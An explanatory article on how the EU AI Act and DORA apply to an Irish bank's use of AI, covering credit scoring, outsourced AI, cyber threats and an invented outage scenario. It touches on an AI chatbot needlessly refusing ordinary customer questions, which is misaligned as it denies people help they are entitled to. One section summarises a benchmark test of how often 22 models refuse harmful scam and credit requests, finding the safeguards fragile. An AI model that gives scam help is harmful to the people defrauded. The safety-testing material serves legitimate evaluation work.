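The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, along with assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. According to the Outlook, this is because these systems directly affect people's access to essential financial services. The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks, use suitable data and document how it works. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee it and monitor its operation. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

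The Irish government has made the Central Bank the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in the financial services it regulates, so the Central Bank checks whether those systems comply with the Act. It is one of Ireland's 15 competent authorities under the Act, a total The Irish Times (2026) noted in an August editorial. A new AI Office is to co-ordinate their work, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). A bank that uses AI to score borrowers and to screen job applicants may have to deal with more than one authority.

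By early July 2026, the government had introduced the Irish Bill that supports this system (Anglo Celt, *Government introduces AI Bill*, 2026). President Connolly has since signed it into law (President of Ireland, *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*).

The start date for the high-risk duties is less certain. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to December 2027, and the Central Bank said in the Outlook that it supported the Commission's simplification measures. But the proposal does not change the law until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it. The invented bank should treat the later date as unconfirmed until its lawyers find the amending regulation in the EU's Official Journal. Without that regulation, the duties already apply.

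Even a confirmed delay would give the bank little reason to put off its testing, because the Consumer Protection Code and the bank's other duties apply in the meantime. A bank that began keeping records in late 2027 would also have no earlier figures to show that its tool had worked.

### Testing the safeguards of general AI models

A customer-service chatbot is not usually high-risk under the Act, but its developer must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. It can still do harm, for example by helping someone plan a scam. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and the Central Bank reports in an appendix to the Outlook how well those safeguards worked in one set of tests.

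The tests come from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that measures how often AI models refuse harmful requests across many kinds of risk. The Central Bank compared 22 models on four categories relevant to finance: insurance eligibility, scams, credit eligibility and other financial matters. Scores range from 0, for a model that answered every harmful request, to 1, for a model that refused them all.

The results varied widely between models, and between categories within a single model. Some models refused nearly every request about scams but answered most requests about credit. The Central Bank concludes that the safeguards are fragile and that both firms and supervisors need to evaluate safety thoroughly.

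The models compared are now several generations old, so the scores are no guide to which one a bank should buy today. The Central Bank warned that newer versions might do better or worse. The benchmark also counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless to customers.

The unevenness is the more useful finding for the invented bank, because it can't infer from a good result on scams how a chatbot would handle questions about credit. It has to test each use separately. It should test the version customers will use, with the bank's own instructions and documents loaded, and include ordinary questions to see whether the chatbot refuses those too.

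## Keeping services running when AI comes from outside providers

The invented bank can test its credit tool thoroughly and still suddenly lose access to it, because the tool runs on another company's computers. Makhlouf warned about such failures several times in 2026, usually in a sentence or two. In the foreword to the Outlook, he calls operational and cyber risks a key concern and says supervisors will again focus on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep serving customers through a disruption and recover from it. In May, Makhlouf (2026) said in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2026:1* that geopolitical tensions and rapid advances in AI were changing cybersecurity, and that the financial system would have to keep adapting to limit disruption to core services. EconoTimes reported that in October he listed cyber threats, interrupted services and dependence on outside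 providers among the concerns of bank boards.

### How AI has changed cyberattacks

In July 2026, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks about how AI helps attackers, which Makhlouf's remarks do not explain. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) wrote that new AI models can find flaws in software and produce working attacks at unprecedented speed. Banks therefore have less time to install a fix before someone exploits the flaw.

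Buch asked each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October 2026. The plan had to cover faster repair of software flaws, better detection of attacks and checks on suppliers. The ECB postponed the deadline for a yearly IT questionnaire by five months to give banks time for this work. The letter does not create a new rulebook. Buch thinks that AI mostly makes existing risks larger and faster-moving, and that DORA's requirements still hold.

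At the time, developers had restricted access to some of the models with the strongest hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and eurozone banks could not use them, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Banks were preparing for attacks by equally capable models without being able to test their own systems with them.

The Central Bank took a similar view in November. Its half-yearly Financial Stability Review found that advances in AI models had made cyber threats more sophisticated, larger and faster, according to The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising*. In his own published comment on the review, Makhlouf mentioned AI only as a possible source of disruption to the labour market.

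Faster repairs create a problem for a bank that buys its AI. The credit tool's supplier might put a security fix and a new version of the model in the same update. The bank wants the fix within hours, but it needs days or weeks to test whether the new model refuses credit to different people. Buch suggests that contracts allow for rapid repairs. The hypothetical bank should also ask for security fixes separately from model changes, so that it can install the fixes at once and still have time to test the new model.

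### What DORA requires

DORA (EU Regulation 2022/2554) applies directly in Ireland. Article 5 gives the board final responsibility for technology risk and requires directors to keep their knowledge up to date. Under Article 28, a firm that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations.

The firm then identifies its critical or important functions, which are those whose failure would materially impair its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Defective performance also counts, so a credit tool that stays online but gives wrong scores can be a DORA problem. In the Outlook, the Central Bank of Ireland asks firms to start from the services that customers depend on and trace the technology behind each one. For loan decisions, the invented bank would list the credit tool, the cloud, the staff login system and the connection to applicants'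 credit records.

A firm must record each contract for a technology service in a register, keep the register current and make it available to supervisors. If a service supports a critical function, the register must also list the subcontractors that the service really depends on. Otherwise, a bank might know who supplies its AI but not whose computers that supplier rents.

DORA also sets minimum contract terms. The provider has to say where it will process data, help the bank during an incident and return the bank's data if the provider goes out of business. For a critical function, it must also accept measurable service targets and inspections by the bank and its supervisors, and keep serving a departing customer during a transition period. A small bank probably could not get all these terms from a large cloud company by bargaining alone.

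Before signing such a contract, the bank has to check for concentration risk by assessing how easily it could replace the provider and how much it already buys from the same company or from closely connected ones. It must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but DORA sets no maximum share of services that one provider can supply. A bank can therefore run every critical service on one cloud, as long as it manages the risk and can justify the choice.

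The exit plan sets out how the bank would leave the provider without disrupting customers or breaking the law. It has to cover the alternatives and how data and services would move, and it has to be tested. It is sensible to write the plan before signing, because the bank has much less bargaining power once its data and staff have moved to the provider's system.

If a serious incident happens anyway, the bank judges its severity by factors such as how many customers it affects, how long it lasts and whether data is lost. If the bank classifies the incident as major, it must send supervisors a first notice within four hours of doing so, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month after that.

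Firms must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, specialists attack the firm's live systems using the methods of real attackers. If the test includes the credit tool, its supplier may have to take part.

### When a bought-in AI model counts as a service

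DORA defines an ICT (information and communication technology) service broadly, as a digital or data service that a provider supplies through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The definition does not depend on whether the service uses AI. A credit model or customer chatbot that a bank reaches over the internet and pays for by subscription clearly fits.

A bank often has no contract with the developer of the AI it uses. For example, it might buy loan software from an Irish company that sends each loan application to a US developer's model. The Irish company is then the direct provider and the US developer is a subcontractor. If the model is essential to loan decisions, the bank needs to record both companies.

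A free model that the bank downloads and runs on its own computers is harder to classify. There may be no ongoing service to put in the register, because no supplier provides updates or support. DORA's general rules on technology risk would still apply to the system, and if the bank ran the model on a rented cloud, the cloud would itself be an ICT service. Using a free model can remove one dependency, but it also leaves the bank to find and fix the model's flaws itself.

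### The gaps supervisors found

The Central Bank reports in the Outlook that, in its early observations under DORA, most firms have written the required policies and frameworks, but putting them fully into practice is still "a work in progress" that needs urgent attention. Senior managers' ownership and oversight of technology remain weak in places. The Central Bank calls gaps in firms' practices common but does not say how many firms have each one.

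It is also concerned that firms report too few incidents, perhaps because their own staff do not report them internally. At the invented bank, a loan officer might find the credit tool frozen, restart it after 40 minutes and tell nobody. The bank would then have no incident to classify, and if the tool froze again, the bank would not know it had happened before.

The Central Bank says firms understand concentration and the difficulty of leaving a supplier better than before, but need credible exit plans, particularly for cloud and managed services. An exit plan that names a second provider is not credible if nobody has moved a copy of the data there and made it work. A bank using an AI model also has to validate the replacement in advance, because an unvalidated model may refuse the wrong people.

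For 2026 the Central Bank planned detailed inspections and reviews of how firms manage outside technology providers and apply DORA.

### An illustrative outage

Suppose the cloud service that runs the bank's credit tool fails. Both the bank and the figures here are invented. Staff can decide 600 of the 1,200 daily applications by hand, and switching to another provider takes three days, so 1,800 applications are waiting when the replacement starts. If the new tool handles all new applications and staff work through the backlog at the same rate as before, they clear it in another three days.

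The backlog is the daily shortfall multiplied by the length of the outage. If the board decides that no more than 900 customers should ever be left waiting, the bank can halve the backlog to meet that limit, either by training enough people to decide 900 applications a day by hand or by cutting the switching time to a day and a half. The board can compare the costs of these two changes, which it could not do if the plan were only to restore the service "as soon as possible".

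The number 600 also needs checking. Loan officers who have relied on the tool for two years may be slower than they were, and some will have moved to other jobs. A practice day without the tool would show how many applications they can decide and whether staff can open the application files, which may be on the same cloud. Buch's letter recommends exercises that cover cloud disruption and fast, large-scale attacks.

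The bank should decide beforehand which customers' applications staff will handle first. A family about to lose a house purchase may suffer more from a three-day delay than someone applying for a second credit card. Without an agreed order, staff will probably start with the easiest cases.

### Concentration that the bank cannot see

The invented bank has ten critical services, and six of them run directly on one company's cloud. If the bank counted only its own cloud contracts, it would put its dependence on that company at 60%. Two more services, fraud alerts and the customer chatbot, come from separate AI suppliers that both rent computers from the same company, so the true share is 80%.

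The count is only a rough measure. Losing payments for an afternoon would harm more people than losing the chatbot for a day, and a failure in one of the cloud company's data centres might not stop all eight services. But the bank needs the higher figure to plan properly. If its backup for the credit tool is a second AI supplier that also uses this cloud, a cloud failure could stop both.

The wider market is concentrated too. Four US companies hold about 70% of the EU cloud market, according to European Parliament research that the Central Bank cites in the Outlook. In Britain, the three largest providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models that financial firms used, up from 18% in 2022, according to Breeden (2024), cited in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). The British figures are two years old and don't measure how much firms rely on the models. In November,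 the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still described heavy reliance on a small group of providers.

Political disputes could also cause outages. The Central Bank warns that trade or technology restrictions could impair access to critical AI services, and it asks firms to consider their options in advance. A second US provider would protect the invented bank if the first had a technical fault, but perhaps not if a US restriction covered both. In *Reinforcing resilience, responding to change* (2026), a February speech to EU ambassadors, Makhlouf said resilience was more likely to come from collaboration and "strategic diversity" than from self-sufficiency. He was talking about Europe's economy, but the same idea applied to a bank would favour using providers in different countries over trying to build everything at home.

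### What EU oversight can do about it

One bank cannot make the cloud market much less concentrated by itself. If the invented bank left its cloud provider, the four largest companies' share would hardly change, and the bank might pay more for a less reliable service. If it split its systems between two clouds, it would have to pay for two sets of skills and defend two sets of systems against attack. Even good exit plans can fail if ten banks all intend to move to the same second provider, because it may not have room for them on the same day.

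DORA partly addresses this objection by putting the most important providers under EU oversight. The EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a provider as critical after considering how much damage its failure would do, which firms depend on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. One of the three then leads oversight of that provider.

The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including IBM, Oracle, SAP and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It contains no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But several of the listed companies also sell AI models, so an AI service can come from a provider under oversight even when the model's developer is not on the list. The authorities update the list every year, so a firm should check the current version before relying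 on it.

The lead authority can demand information, inspect the provider and recommend changes. A provider that withholds information or obstructs an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A provider can refuse to follow a recommendation if it gives its reasons, though the authority can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can then order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

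This last power is least credible when a firm depends most heavily on the provider. Ordering the invented bank to leave the cloud at once would stop eight of its ten critical services, which is what the oversight is supposed to prevent. The authorities also cannot create a new competitor or overrule a foreign government that restricts exports. They can examine a provider's security and recovery plans in a way no small customer could, which should make failures rarer, but the bank still has to be able to cope with one.

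For loan decisions, the best fallback may be the bank's old scorecard, which wrongly scored only one more applicant a day than the AI tool. If the bank kept the scorecard up to date on its own computers, a three-day outage would cause about three extra wrong scores instead of leaving 1,800 people waiting. The scorecard would work equally well during a cyberattack on the supplier, a cloud failure or a trade dispute, as long as the bank could still access its loan application files.

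Payments have no such simple substitute, because a bank cannot settle them alone. The Central Bank is working with industry and government on how the financial system could keep payments and other critical services running during a system-wide disruption.
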